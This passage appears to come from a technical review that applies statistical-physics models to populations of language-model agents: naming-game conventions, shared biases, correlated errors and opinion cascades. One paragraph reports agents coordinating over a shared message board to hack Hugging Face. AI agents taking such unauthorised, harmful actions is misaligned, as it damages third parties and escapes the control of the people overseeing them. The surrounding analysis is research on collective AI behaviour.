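A consensus on the less favoured name can also be fragile. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that in groups of 48 Llama 3 agents, one committed agent (2% of the group) that always used the other name was enough to overturn it. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents. Among Llama 2 agents, overturning a convention took committed agents making up 67% of the group. One agent is already 2% to 4% of the population in groups this small, so the experiment cannot measure smaller thresholds.

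Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the game to much larger populations by limiting it to two words. An agent that remembers up to five meetings can then have only 1,365 different memories. For each possible memory, the researchers recorded the probability that a model picks each word, then ran the simulations from this table without calling the model again. They checked the method on Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, using a shorter memory. Of 64 recorded probabilities, 4 differed significantly from those of freely generated answers, about as many as chance would produce. The two methods also agreed closely for the three combinations of model and word pair on which they were compared. The results for the largest populations still depend on the recorded tables.

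The experiments tested eleven word pairs with four models, Phi-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen QwQ-32B, using words already known to elicit biased responses. As the population grew, one word in a pair won more often, until every run that reached consensus ended with it. For GPT-4o and the pair White/African, for example, "African" won 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs at four increasing population sizes. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents for Llama with short/tall to about 10,000 for Qwen with Black/White.

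A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. Chance shifts the early split in a population of N agents by about 1/√N. If the agents' reactions to their memories push the split towards one word by δ, the population reliably settles on that word once N is well above 1/δ². This takes only a handful of agents when δ is 0.5, but on the order of 10,000 when δ is 0.01. Copies of one model share the same bias, so it does not average out as more of them join.

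For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replace the simulation with an equation. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting one with memory j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term is the rate at which agents lose memory k by having a new meeting, and the second is the rate at which agents acquire it. When agents remember five meetings, there are 1,365 coupled equations, one for each possible memory. A consensus is a steady solution if agents who remember only one word always repeat it. To test whether the consensus is stable, Flint and colleagues calculate whether a few deviating agents would grow in number or die out.

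For GPT-4o and Phi-4, consensus on either word is stable in all eleven pairs. The outcome in a large population is therefore certain only for a given starting point. In the simulations, the agents always started with empty memories. If the same agents started with a history that favoured the other word strongly enough, they would settle on that word instead. For Llama 3.1, consensus on either word is stable in only two of the pairs.

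Llama populations playing with less/more or old/young were exceptions to the general pattern, because they more often failed to converge once they exceeded a certain size. For less/more, consensus on either word is unstable, so a large population remains mixed. Small groups still reach agreement because chance can lead every agent to the same word, much as it gathers a small ant colony at one food source in Kirman's model. In another exception, a few small Qwen groups failed to converge when playing with husband/wife.

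Group size had opposite effects in the two kinds of experiment. When agents saw full lists of opinions, larger groups of the older models were less likely to agree. In the naming game, nearly all groups agreed, and larger ones did so more predictably. Flint and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agents see, since agents in the naming game cannot see the state of the population. This is plausible, and Itkin's tally experiment supports it. But agents in the naming game also have a memory and earn rewards for matching, and nobody has yet varied these three features separately.

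### When a thousand agents are few

Reported deployments have already exceeded most of these group sizes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used a shared message board over several days to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents were on the board.

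Whether a population of 1,200 is large depends on what one wants to predict. The table applies the earlier formulas to this population and to a hypothetical one of 30,000, assuming all-to-all contact in the first three rows.

| Quantity | Formula | 1,200 agents | 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur of the threshold in K, identical agents | N^(−1/2) | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| Blur of the threshold in K, random fixed preferences | about N^(−1/3) | 0.09 | 0.03 |
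| K needed for unanimity | (ln N)/2 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Largest cluster, if each extra member halves its probability | log₂ N | 10 | 15 |

With K = 1.5, a population of 1,200 identical agents is practically infinite, and the Curie-Weiss equation predicts the size of the majority to within about a percentage point. With K = 1.02, the same population is effectively small, because K lies inside the blurred region, where chance has a large effect on the split.

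Even 30,000 agents is a small population for studying rare clusters. Making a population 25 times as large increases the size of its largest cluster by only about half, so an experimenter looking for the power laws of a Griffiths phase would gain little from the extra agents.

In the naming game, a population of 1,200 agents is large enough that the outcome is certain for many word pairs, but not for Black/White with Qwen, which needed about 10,000 agents. A population of 30,000 would exceed every such threshold that Flint and colleagues found.

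In a large system, agents are also unlikely to see a full list of opinions. With 30,000 agents, the models would have to read 900 million list entries in a single round of the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues. Designers would probably supply a summary, a sample or a message board instead, and the tally experiment shows that such a choice can change K. A value of K measured with lists of 50 opinions may therefore not apply to the larger system.

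In the formulas, N is the number of agents that influence one another. If 1,200 agents work in 50 separate teams of equal size, each team behaves like a group of 24. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked in separate sandboxes but shared a message board, so N depends on how much of the board each agent read.

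## Whether identical copies of one model restore universality

Most of the departures described so far begin with fixed differences between units, which copies of one language model with the same instructions do not have. Two copies that read the same text give each answer with the same probability, so the only randomness is annealed. A regular grid of copies therefore has no unequal couplings to test with the Harris criterion, no opposed camps and no rare clusters of strong imitators. If nothing else matters, copies that imitate their neighbours on a grid should belong to the Ising class, and copies that all see one another should belong to the mean-field class, whichever company trained the model. The similar response curves that De Marzo and colleagues found in nine models fit this expectation.

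The argument is right about differences between agents. But the Ising class also requires the two options to be interchangeable, and copies of a model share its biases toward one option.

### A shared bias acts as a common field

A bias h that every agent shares is a common field, so it leaves no sharp transition and no critical exponent to measure. The steady split satisfies m = tanh(Km + h). With h = 0.05, a lone agent picks its preferred option 52.5% of the time. At the threshold, K = 1, a population with this bias settles at m = 0.50, a split of 75–25, whereas without the bias m would be 0. The same bias gives a split of 61–39 at K = 0.8 and 86–14 at K = 1.2.

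Adding more copies does not average out a bias they all share, whereas random preferences of width 0.3 leave a net field of about 0.01 among 1,000 agents and 0.0003 among a million. In this respect, a large population with varied preferences is closer to the textbook case than one made of identical copies.

In a small group, random fluctuations can hide the bias. Substituting m = xN^(−1/4) at the threshold, as in the earlier calculation for finite populations, makes the field's contribution to the exponent hN^(3/4)x. The bias therefore matters once h exceeds about N^(−3/4), which is 0.17 for 11 agents and 0.006 for 1,000.

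In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) applied an equation of this type to agents that answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. In one task the agents chose between the symbols O and I, and in another they assigned work, such as arranging food or coordinating a security detail, to a woman's or a man's name. Neither task has a correct answer, so a lopsided result reflects bias. Okawa could also set the bias directly by adding a constant to the model's internal score for one answer. Even a weak bias produced near-unanimity within a few rounds at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model pick its most likely answer more often, but not at a high temperature.

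Okawa interprets this as a phase transition that the small number of agents has rounded into a crossover. With a nonzero bias, however, the same equation gives a smooth change even for infinitely many agents. Small size and bias are probably both present as causes in a group of 11, the size for which Okawa plots the small-group theory, and separating them would require much larger groups.

The effect of temperature is also ambiguous, because lowering it strengthens both the bias and the imitation. An agent that picks O 52.5% of the time at temperature 1 picks it 73% of the time at 0.1 and practically always at 0.01. At 0.01, agents would agree even if they never saw one another's answers. When Okawa fitted the equation to recorded debates about names, the imitation strength was negative for the GPT models, so if that fit is right, imitation cannot explain their agreement. The first round,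 in which agents answer independently, is a natural control. In a more realistic task, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents chose stocks. At low temperature, a modest initial preference for US companies became a consensus within one or two further rounds, so interaction did contribute to the agreement there.

As the naming game showed, an agent's first choice does not reveal the bias of a group. Flint and colleagues found that interaction can even reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay" more often. The experiment randomized the order of the words, so their position in the prompt does not explain the reversal. Zero field therefore requires that, in every situation, an agent is as likely to pick one option as it is to pick the other in the mirror-image situation.

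### Identical agents on a square grid

De Nobili tested identical agents in the Ising model's setting. Each site of an L × L grid with connected opposite edges holds an agent in the state "yes" or "no". At each step the program picks a site at random, tells its agent the states of the four neighbours and asks which state it would like to have. The agents ran on three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini 3.8B and Mistral 7B, and only the sampling temperature T varied. The study took about a billion model calls.

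Models tend to prefer one of the two words, so in half of the runs the two were swapped, with "yes" standing for −1 instead of +1. Averaging over both halves cancels the direction of the bias. But the assignment stays fixed throughout each run, and every agent in the run still leans towards the same word. De Nobili acknowledges that the protocol does not restore the symmetry within a run.

The bias and the imitation can be estimated separately from the record of updates. Let k be the sum of the four neighbours' states, from −4 to 4, and P the probability that the agent picks +1. The fit is

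ln(P/(1 − P)) = 2(h + Jk),

which is exact for an Ising model that updates one unit at a time. J is the coupling to one neighbour, and the Ising threshold is J = 0.44 at h = 0. The exponent γ/ν in the last column describes how fast the peak of the susceptibility grows with L.

| Model | Fitted bias h | Fitted coupling J | γ/ν (Ising: 1.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 at the lowest temperature | 0.35 at the same temperature | 1.02 ± 0.05 |
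| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 2.7, falling to near zero by T = 0.3 | about 0 throughout | 1.75 ± 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.3 at T = 0.4, falling slowly | 0.1 to 0.2, very uncertain | 2.01 ± 0.04 |

Llama has the strongest coupling of the three, but its bias is far stronger than its coupling. When its four neighbours are evenly split between the two words, a Llama agent with these values picks its preferred word 99.6% of the time, and it does so 94% of the time when all four are against it. De Nobili concludes that the agents mostly reach "consensus by shared preference", each following the same bias on its own. Their agreement would then be no better evidence for an answer than the same answer given repeatedly by a single agent.

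The choice of words probably increased the bias. De Marzo and colleagues found a strong bias with "yes" and "no" but only a weak one with the letters k and z. In De Nobili's preliminary runs, changing the prompt also greatly changed the balance between h and J, so the fitted values describe three models under one prompt.

### What the exponents measure

One can calculate the susceptibility, the response of m to a weak field, from the fluctuations of m. De Nobili uses

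χ = (N/T)(mean(m²) − mean(|m|)²).

At the Ising critical point, m² shrinks as L^(−1/4). Multiplying it by N = L² gives a quantity that grows as L^(7/4), so the exponent is 1.75. If the agents are independent, the variance of m is (1 − m²)/N. Multiplying this by N/T gives χ = (1 − m²)/T at every size, so the exponent is zero.

De Nobili treats the three different exponents as strong evidence against a universal Ising transition. That inference holds only if the exponents describe the agents' collective behaviour, which is doubtful for at least two of the models.

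De Nobili attributes Mistral's exponent of 2 to small independent fluctuations around a uniformly aligned state, reasoning that they make the variance of the total grow in proportion to N. That scaling is correct, but the formula for the susceptibility χ uses the variance of the average, which falls as 1/N. Independent fluctuations would give a χ of at most 1/T, or 0.83 at T = 1.2, whereas the reported peak is near 80 at L = 35.

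The label swap offers a better explanation. On a grid with L = 20 at T = 1.2, Mistral runs with the original labels had m near 1, while runs with swapped labels had m near −0.5. De Nobili averages the moments over runs before calculating χ. Pooling equal numbers of runs with |m| = 1 and |m| = 0.5 gives |m| a variance of 0.25² = 0.0625, even if m does not fluctuate at all within a run. This contributes

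N × 0.0625/T,

which is about 64 for L = 35 and T = 1.2, and 77 at T = 1.0, the other end of the broad peak. If the gap between the two sets of runs does not depend on L, this contribution grows exactly as L². The exponent of 2.01 therefore probably reflects the difference between two sets of runs, with no bearing on how Mistral agents influence one another.

That difference is unexplained. De Nobili attributes it to Mistral's strong bias, but if the swap only renames the states, even an extreme bias should give mirror-image results, such as m = 1 and m = −1. Something else must differ between the two sets. The swap may have changed the wording of the prompt in some other way, or the runs may have been so short that their results still depended on the starting states.

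Phi's exponent matches the Ising value, but De Nobili rightly hesitates to call this Ising behaviour, because agents with no coupling cannot form large correlated patches. De Nobili's explanation is that the bias weakens steeply as temperature rises, but this would not make fluctuations at a given temperature grow with L. At Phi's peak, |m| is about 0.65 and T is 0.225, so independent agents would have χ ≈ 2.6 at every grid size. Either the fit misses some coupling or the pooled runs differ from one another. A spread of 0.14 in |m| between runs would raise χ to about 11 at L = 10 and 53 at L = 24, giving an apparent exponent of 1.76. But Phi's two sets of runs were nearly mirror images at L = 20, so a spread that large may be unlikely.

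For Llama, a spread of only 0.04 would be enough to give independent agents an apparent exponent of about 1. De Nobili reports substantial variation between Llama runs at temperatures from 0.4 to 0.8, the range that contains its peak. Calculating χ within each run and then averaging would show how much of the growth remains.

The fits also use few sizes. Llama and Phi have four, from L = 10 to L = 24, a factor of 2.4. Mistral's fit uses only even widths up to 30, which leaves just 10, 20 and 30 of the widths listed for that model. De Nobili dropped the odd widths because they gave different exponents, most noticeably for Llama, and attributes this partly to frustrated loops, which arise when neighbours tend to disagree. Whether the width is odd or even should not matter among agents that only imitate, so the discrepancy is another sign that the exponents are unreliable.

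Small grids can give accurate exponents under better conditions. *Phase transitions and critical exponents in the six-vertex model on kagome lattices* (2025) reports a conventional simulation of a physical model on grids with widths from 10 to 42. The analysis first located the critical point, which gave a thermal exponent (the scaling exponent y for distance from the threshold) of 1.01 ± 0.02, and then found γ/ν = 1.76 ± 0.01. Both agree with the Ising values of 1 and 1.75, and two independent matches are much less likely to occur by chance than one.

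The finding that bias outweighs imitation comes directly from the update records, so it does not depend on any of these exponents. The evidence is strongest for Llama and Phi, and weaker for Mistral, whose agents so rarely saw a majority against their preferred word that De Nobili had to combine data from neighbouring temperatures. The experiment thus shows why these particular grids should have no Ising transition, but not what identical agents would do without the bias.

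### What a test at zero field would need

The bias must be too small to have a noticeable effect even on the largest grid. On a square grid, coarse-graining by a factor ℓ multiplies a field h by ℓ^(15/8), so a grid of width L looks unbiased only if h is well below L^(−15/8). The table lists this limit and the one for all-to-all contact, each with the corresponding preference of an agent whose neighbours are evenly split.

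| Number of agents | Limit on h, all-to-all | Preference | Limit on h, square grid | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 51.6% | 0.013 | 50.7% |
| 576 (L = 24) | 0.009 | 50.4% | 0.0026 | 50.13% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 50.05% | 0.0002 | 50.009% |

Distinguishing 50.13% from an even split with reasonable confidence would take about 600,000 sampled answers. With open models, the experimenter can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly instead of sampling.

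There are two ways to remove the bias that remains after choosing neutral labels. One is to swap the labels at random at every update, as De Marzo and colleagues did. But this divides the coupling J by cosh²(h), so for the Llama values above, J would drop from 0.35 to about 0.005 and the grid would stay disordered. The other is to add a constant to the score of the less favoured word, using the same control Okawa used to introduce bias. This leaves J unchanged, but a single constant balances only one situation, so the experimenter has to check that the others are symmetric too.

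If the second method makes the log-odds of the two words symmetric at one temperature, they stay symmetric at all temperatures, because temperature divides them. Temperature then changes only how strongly agents imitate each other, as it does with spins in a magnet. If De Nobili's fit still holds without the bias, a Llama grid would reach the Ising threshold at a temperature of about 0.04, slightly below the lowest temperature in the study.

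Simulating the grid does not require a billion model calls, because the agents have no memory and see only four neighbours. Their behaviour is fully described by 16 probabilities, one for each possible ordered list of the neighbours' states. An experimenter could record these once and use the table to simulate far larger grids, as Flint and colleagues did for the naming game. The table would also show whether agents respond only to the number of neighbours in each state or also to their order in the prompt.

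Even then, Ising exponents would not be guaranteed. De Nobili points out that the agents may violate detailed balance, the equilibrium condition that every change happens as often as its reverse. This alone does not rule out the Ising class. The majority-vote model, in which units follow their neighbours' majority with a fixed error rate, violates detailed balance and still has Ising exponents on a square grid. A convincing test would therefore locate the threshold, measure at least two exponents there, and repeat this with several prompts and models.

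This test is possible only for options that are interchangeable in principle, such as two letters. When agents choose between US and foreign stocks, the options differ in substance, so swapping their names doesn't remove the preference. An experimenter could offset the preference with a constant, but nobody would have a reason to do so in a deployed system, where the preference would act on the agents as a field.

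### Whether different models share the field

If copies of one model share a bias, using several models from different companies might cancel it for some choices. Flint and colleagues found that when populations chose between the words "her" and "his", those of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and those of GPT-4o and Llama on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences. But on questions of fact and judgement, the evidence suggests that different models often err in the same direction.

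Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among the questions that both models got wrong, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
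| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more on HELM and 7 more on HuggingFace. On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect than company, with agreement rising about 5 points for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. Switching to another company's best model may therefore add less diversity than expected.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. But some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, and independent, accurate firms would have rejected them too.

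Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, but the standard formula, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), gives 1.2. A value of 1.3 is the limit for an unlimited number of models with this correlation.

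The correlation is hard to interpret because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Both models' errors include the same outcome, and this alone makes the errors correlated. For example, if 30% of events happened and two forecasters' guesses had a standard deviation of 0.25 and were independent of each other and of the outcome, their errors would also have a correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts the figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these come from earlier work on other questions.

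A simpler result in the same study is more relevant to the common field. All three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so a mix of them would still be biased upward.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that whether such agreement is excessive depends on how often one expects independent models to agree. Garg also co-wrote the paper on correlated errors. Suppose that on every question one tempting wrong answer attracts three quarters of all errors, and two others split the rest evenly. When two independent models both err, they would then pick the same wrong answer 59% of the time, almost exactly the HELM figure.

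Jo and colleagues' statistical model gives each answer option its own difficulty, so it can account for tempting wrong answers. With this baseline, most of the excess agreement on HELM disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. The estimate also depends on which models the analysis includes. When they fitted the baseline to OpenAI's models alone, those models did not seem unusually similar, because the fit explained their shared mistakes by question difficulty. Adding other companies' models made the similarity visible. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

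On HELM, they cannot tell whether the models are independent or so similar that the data contain too little disagreement to reveal it. On HuggingFace, models still formed clusters that followed developer and model family more closely than accuracy or strengths in particular subjects, which they take as evidence of some monoculture.

For collective behaviour, much of this dispute is about what to call the shared tendency. If every model leans towards the same wrong answer before any discussion, the equation for m contains the same common field whether the lean is attributed to the question or to the models' similar training. The source does matter when choosing a remedy, because a more varied set of models could weaken a field that comes from shared training but would do little about one that comes from the question.

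## Language-model agents that differ or sit on uneven networks

Copies of one model are statistically identical only while they read equivalent text. In most applications the text is not equivalent, because designers give agents different personas, roles and partners, and each agent builds up its own history. The table shows where these differences enter the equations used so far, assuming nobody edits the prompts or the network during a run.

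| What differs | How it acts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona with a leaning on the question | random field | whole run |
| Instruction to be agreeable or stubborn | unequal imitation strength K | whole run |
| Friendly and unfriendly contacts | unequal couplings, possibly negative | whole run |
| Number of contacts | unequal K, if agents respond to the number | whole run |
| Memory of recent exchanges | shifting preference | a few rounds |

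If the personas lean one way on average, the average lean acts as a common field and adds to any bias of the base model. Only each persona's deviation from that average acts as a random field.

Whether memory counts as quenched depends on how long it lasts compared with the collective behaviour. Itkin gave DeepSeek's chat model controlled histories of past interactions and measured how its attitude then changed. The latest interaction had a weight of 0.27, and earlier ones formed a tail with 47% of that weight, which vanished within a few interactions. Such a short memory changes faster than a stable majority, so a theory can include it in the agent's response. But if an agent keeps its whole transcript, a chance event in the first round may tilt its answers for the rest of the run, and identical copies could acquire lasting preferences that nobody gave them.

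### An Ising-type rule for agents with personas

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran 9,600 communities of 32 agents on four small models. Each agent had its own persona. For political statements, the personas were short profiles based on real people. For maths problems with two possible answers, each agent saw the worked solution to a different problem, which stood in for expertise. Fixed ties, labelled friendly or unfriendly, linked some agents. In each of eight rounds, all agents read their contacts' latest messages, sorted by type of tie, then voted and wrote a new message giving one reason for their view.

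Opinions hardened over the rounds, and most communities moved towards consensus or split into two committed camps. On maths problems, majorities switched from incorrect to correct answers more often than from correct to incorrect ones. On political statements, three of the four models drifted to the right.

To predict these changes, El and colleagues fitted a rule for the probability P that an agent votes +1 in the next round. It amounts to

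ln(P/(1 − P)) = aF + bU + g,

where F is the sum of the friendly contacts' votes, U is the sum of the unfriendly contacts' votes, and g is the agent's own leaning on the question. (They write the rule with three couplings, but only the two combinations a and b matter.) They estimated g from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the text of the persona and the question.

The simplest Ising version assumes that an unfriendly tie repels an agent as strongly as a friendly tie attracts it, so b = −a. That version did little better than guessing in several cases. The fitted a lay between 0.99 and 3.03, while b lay between −0.47 and 0.73 and was positive in six of the eight combinations of model and question type. Agents therefore usually followed even their unfriendly contacts, though less strongly than their friendly ones. Labeling a tie as hostile doesn't guarantee that it acts as a negative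 coupling.

Agents seldom changed sides, so El and colleagues weighted changes and non-changes equally in their scores. Always predicting no change therefore scores 50% for the next round. The table gives the scores for maths problems on random networks not used for fitting. The mean-field baseline keeps each agent's leaning but replaces its contacts with the community average.

| Model | Next round: mean field | Next round: fitted rule | All rounds from the start: mean field | All rounds from the start: fitted rule |
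|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 85% | 56% | 66% |
| Gemma 3n | 73% | 81% | 68% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73% | 85% | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 76% | 61% | 61% |

Information about the network clearly helps predict the next round. When the rule predicts the whole discussion from the opening votes, the advantage nearly disappears for Gemma and Llama. More of the advantage remains on political statements, where the score for GPT-4o-mini is 77%, against 57% for the mean-field baseline.

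For GPT-4o-mini, El and colleagues also tested the rule on three types of network left out of the fit, including square and triangular grids. Its scores ranged from 85% to 98% for the next round and from 60% to 89% for whole discussions. The rule reproduced the shares of communities that kept, lost or switched their majority to within about 3 percentage points on average for maths and 5 for politics. It predicts these shares better than the outcome for a single community, which depends partly on chance. Repeated runs with the same agents, question and network often ended differently.

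### Good fit and universality

The fitted rule is a logistic regression, the standard statistical model of a yes-or-no choice. It fits whenever the influences of an agent's contacts roughly add up, whether or not the system is near a critical point, so the good fit is not evidence of universality. El and colleagues used 32 agents in nearly all communities and did not measure any critical exponents.

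Most of the predictive power, however, comes from the two couplings rather than from the many parameters in g. Estimating g takes a weight for each entry of the embeddings, which usually have hundreds or thousands of entries, but a version with g alone scored only 45% to 61% on new questions.

The two answers to a maths problem are not interchangeable either. When El and colleagues let a friend's influence depend on whether the friend was right, correct friends had 11% to 17% more total pull in all four models. They conclude that this drives groups towards the truth. Suppose a correct friend adds a_T to the log-odds of the correct answer and a wrong one subtracts a_F. With s = +1 for a correct friend and −1 for a wrong one, the influence is

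(a_T + a_F)s/2 + (a_T − a_F)/2.

The second term pushes an agent towards the correct answer by a constant amount for each friend, about 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini, whatever that friend thinks. The same data would therefore also fit agents that follow all friends equally but lean further towards the correct answer the more friends they hear from. In either case the term acts as a common field, which rules out a sharp transition.

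El and colleagues also claim that the communities operate below a critical social temperature, which would explain why opinions harden. They divided the right-hand side of the fitted rule by a temperature, simulated it for 500 steps at each of 41 temperatures between 0.05 and 20, and found the temperature at which |m| fluctuated most. The fitted rule corresponds to a temperature of 1, and the average peak was above 1 for every combination of model and question type.

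This is a property of the simulated rule, since the agents themselves never ran at other social temperatures. Such a peak can also occur without any interaction, for example among 32 agents that never communicate and each pick the same option 73% of the time. At low temperature their choices hardly vary, so |m| hardly fluctuates. The fluctuations grow as the temperature rises, until m is so close to zero that taking its absolute value reduces them. They peak at a temperature of about 1.3, and if that peak marked a critical temperature, these agents would be below it too. The fitted couplings show that El and colleagues' agents influence each other, but the position of the peak doesn't show that this influence creates the order.

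### Two contacts of ten and twenty of a hundred

El and colleagues' rule adds up the votes of an agent's contacts, whereas a unit in the Curie-Weiss model responds to the average of its contacts' states. This difference matters on uneven networks. If agents respond only to the average, the average state u at the end of a link satisfies u = tanh(Ku) however many contacts each agent has, and order grows with the usual exponent of 1/2. The special exponents for networks with hubs arise only if hubs respond more strongly than other units.

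*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) measures which of the two behaviors language-model agents show. An agent running on Mistral 7B sees a political post, learns that m of the k accounts it follows support the post, and decides whether to share it. For each of four posts, they queried the agent 200 times for every m at each of 147 values of k up to 155, making about two million queries per post.

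When 2 of its 10 contacts shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 did, the same fraction, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The next table shows the point at which the agent becomes more likely than not to share.

| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6 or 7 |
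| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

As an agent's number of contacts rises, the fraction of them needed for it to act falls but the number needed grows, so agents respond to neither alone. Baumann and Starnini say this agrees with the finding by De Marzo and colleagues that majority-following weakens in larger groups. The two findings agree only that group size matters, because here a well-connected agent needs a smaller fraction to act. The prompt gives both numbers, so the cause can't be difficulty in reading long lists, which Itkin's tally experiment points to for GPT-4o.

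Baumann and Starnini then ran cascades among 1,000 such agents on three kinds of network. Two were random networks with an average of 2 and 5 contacts, and the third had hubs and an average of about 6. A few randomly chosen agents share the post at the start. Others decide each time another contact shares it, and nobody can take a share back. If f(m, k) is the probability of sharing at a single decision, an agent with m sharing contacts has shared by then with probability

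F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k))(1 − f(2, k)) … (1 − f(m, k)).

Five decisions with a 10% chance each add up to 41%.

In theory, the final size of a cascade follows from q, the probability that a link leads to an agent that has shared. It satisfies q = G(q), which, like the Curie-Weiss equation, can be solved graphically by finding where the curve G(q) crosses the line q. The cascade stops at the lowest crossing. If a slightly larger fraction of agents that share at the start makes that crossing disappear, the cascade continues to a much higher one, and its final size jumps.

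On the network with 5 contacts and on the one with hubs, cascades of all four posts jumped in this way. The share of initial sharers needed for a cascade to reach half of the agents ranged from about 6% to 21%. On the sparse network, the final reach of three posts grew continuously with the initial share. The fourth post, in favour of gun ownership, jumped from an initial share of 1.6% to a final share of 73%. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared this post, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. On this network, an agent reached through a link has two further contacts on average, so a small cascade can sustain itself only if roughly half or more of such agents share the post after one contact does. The same model on the same network can show a continuous or a discontinuous transition, depending on the text of the post.

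### The cost of ignoring the number of contacts

Baumann and Starnini tested what happens when researchers measure only the fraction. They averaged the response curves over all values of k and gave every agent the averaged curve. On the network with hubs, the predicted final share was then off by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. Averaging this way exaggerates the error because it counts every value of k equally, which gives the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts 94% of the weight. Weighting by the number of agents still leaves an error of at least 2.9 points for every post and network.

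Assigning every agent the response measured at k = 155, as if it came from one large group, also fails. The post spreads widely in every network, even from the smallest initial share, if agents apply that response to the fraction, but it hardly spreads if they apply it to the number.

A small error in the response matters most near a tipping point. If each link to an additional sharer leads on average to G′ further such links, the total effect is 1 + G′ + G′² + … = 1/(1 − G′), which is ten times the initial effect at G′ = 0.9. Because the size and even the direction of the error depend on where the response curve is wrong, Baumann and Starnini find that no adjustment based on the network alone can correct a measurement that ignores k.

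With the full table of f(m, k), the theory closely reproduces the simulated cascades, including their tipping points. This is expected, as the paper notes, because the agents have no memory and see only the post and the two numbers. More surprisingly, the post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier among the agents than the theory predicted from their measured responses. One possible cause is sampling errors in f, which accumulate over repeated decisions.

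The theory predicts the tipping point without using a universality class, and membership in a class would not give that point. The theory contains no critical exponent and needs no symmetry between sharing and not sharing. But researchers have to measure the response for each model, prompt and post, and the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. Agents with different personas would each need their own table. The formula for F fails for agents with memory, because their successive decisions are no longer independent. Baumann and Starnini tested one model and one prompt, so whether other models respond to k in the same way is also unknown.

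### When communities see different signals

Agents can also differ because they receive different information. Itkin asked when one average agent can represent a whole population. He fitted response curves to DeepSeek's decisions in EconAgent, a simulated economy whose households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. He then used these curves to simulate populations, without calling DeepSeek again, and compared the results with the prediction for one average agent.

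If everyone sees the same signal, the error falls as N^(−1/2), because only individual randomness separates the population from its average. Now suppose that the population consists of B equally large communities and that community b sees the signal g plus its own error δ_b. The errors are independent, average to zero and have a typical size σ. Let A(g) be the average response to g. The average agent predicts A(g), but even with infinitely many members in every community, the true average differs from this by

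(1/B) Σ_b [A(g + δ_b) − A(g)].

N does not appear, so adding agents to the communities cannot reduce this difference. For small errors, each bracket is about A′δ_b + A″δ_b²/2, where A′ is the slope of the response and A″ its curvature. The slope terms partly cancel between communities and, for bell-shaped errors, leave an average absolute error of

0.80 |A′| σ/√B.

With a slope of 1 and σ = 0.1, that comes to 0.036 for 5 communities and 0.009 for 80, whether each has a thousand members or a million. The curvature terms all have the same sign, so they leave a bias of A″σ²/2 however many communities there are.

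Even if every agent has its own private error (B = N), the total error stops falling at around N* = 4A′²/(A″²σ²) agents, where the two contributions are equal. Itkin calculates N* ≈ 25,000 for spending decisions, whose curve is nearly straight, and 29 for decisions about work, whose curve flattens. In his simulations with private errors, the error for work had already stopped falling, at 0.018, with 100 agents. This contradicted his prediction that private errors would average out, and he identified curvature as the cause only afterwards. The same curvature explains how the error depends on the number of communities. Going from 5 to 80 communities reduced the error by a factor of 1.93, close to the 2.0 given by the formula, whereas a straight response would give 4.

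The set-up mathematically guarantees that the floor exists, so the simulations mainly check the arithmetic. They also show how curved real models' responses are. Itkin repeated the test with 13 sets of decisions from models by five companies. In all of them except GPT-4o-mini's, a calculation that treats each community separately removed most of the error. The curvature bias ranged from about 0.0001 to 0.018, so the number of agents at which private errors stop averaging out depends strongly on the model and prompt.

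In a social network, the recommendation algorithm determines which signals agents have in common. If a community's error is constant over time, it acts as a random field common to all its members. If these fields have typical size s, a thousand agents in ten communities have an average field of about s/√10, instead of the s/√1000 they would have if each agent's field were independent.

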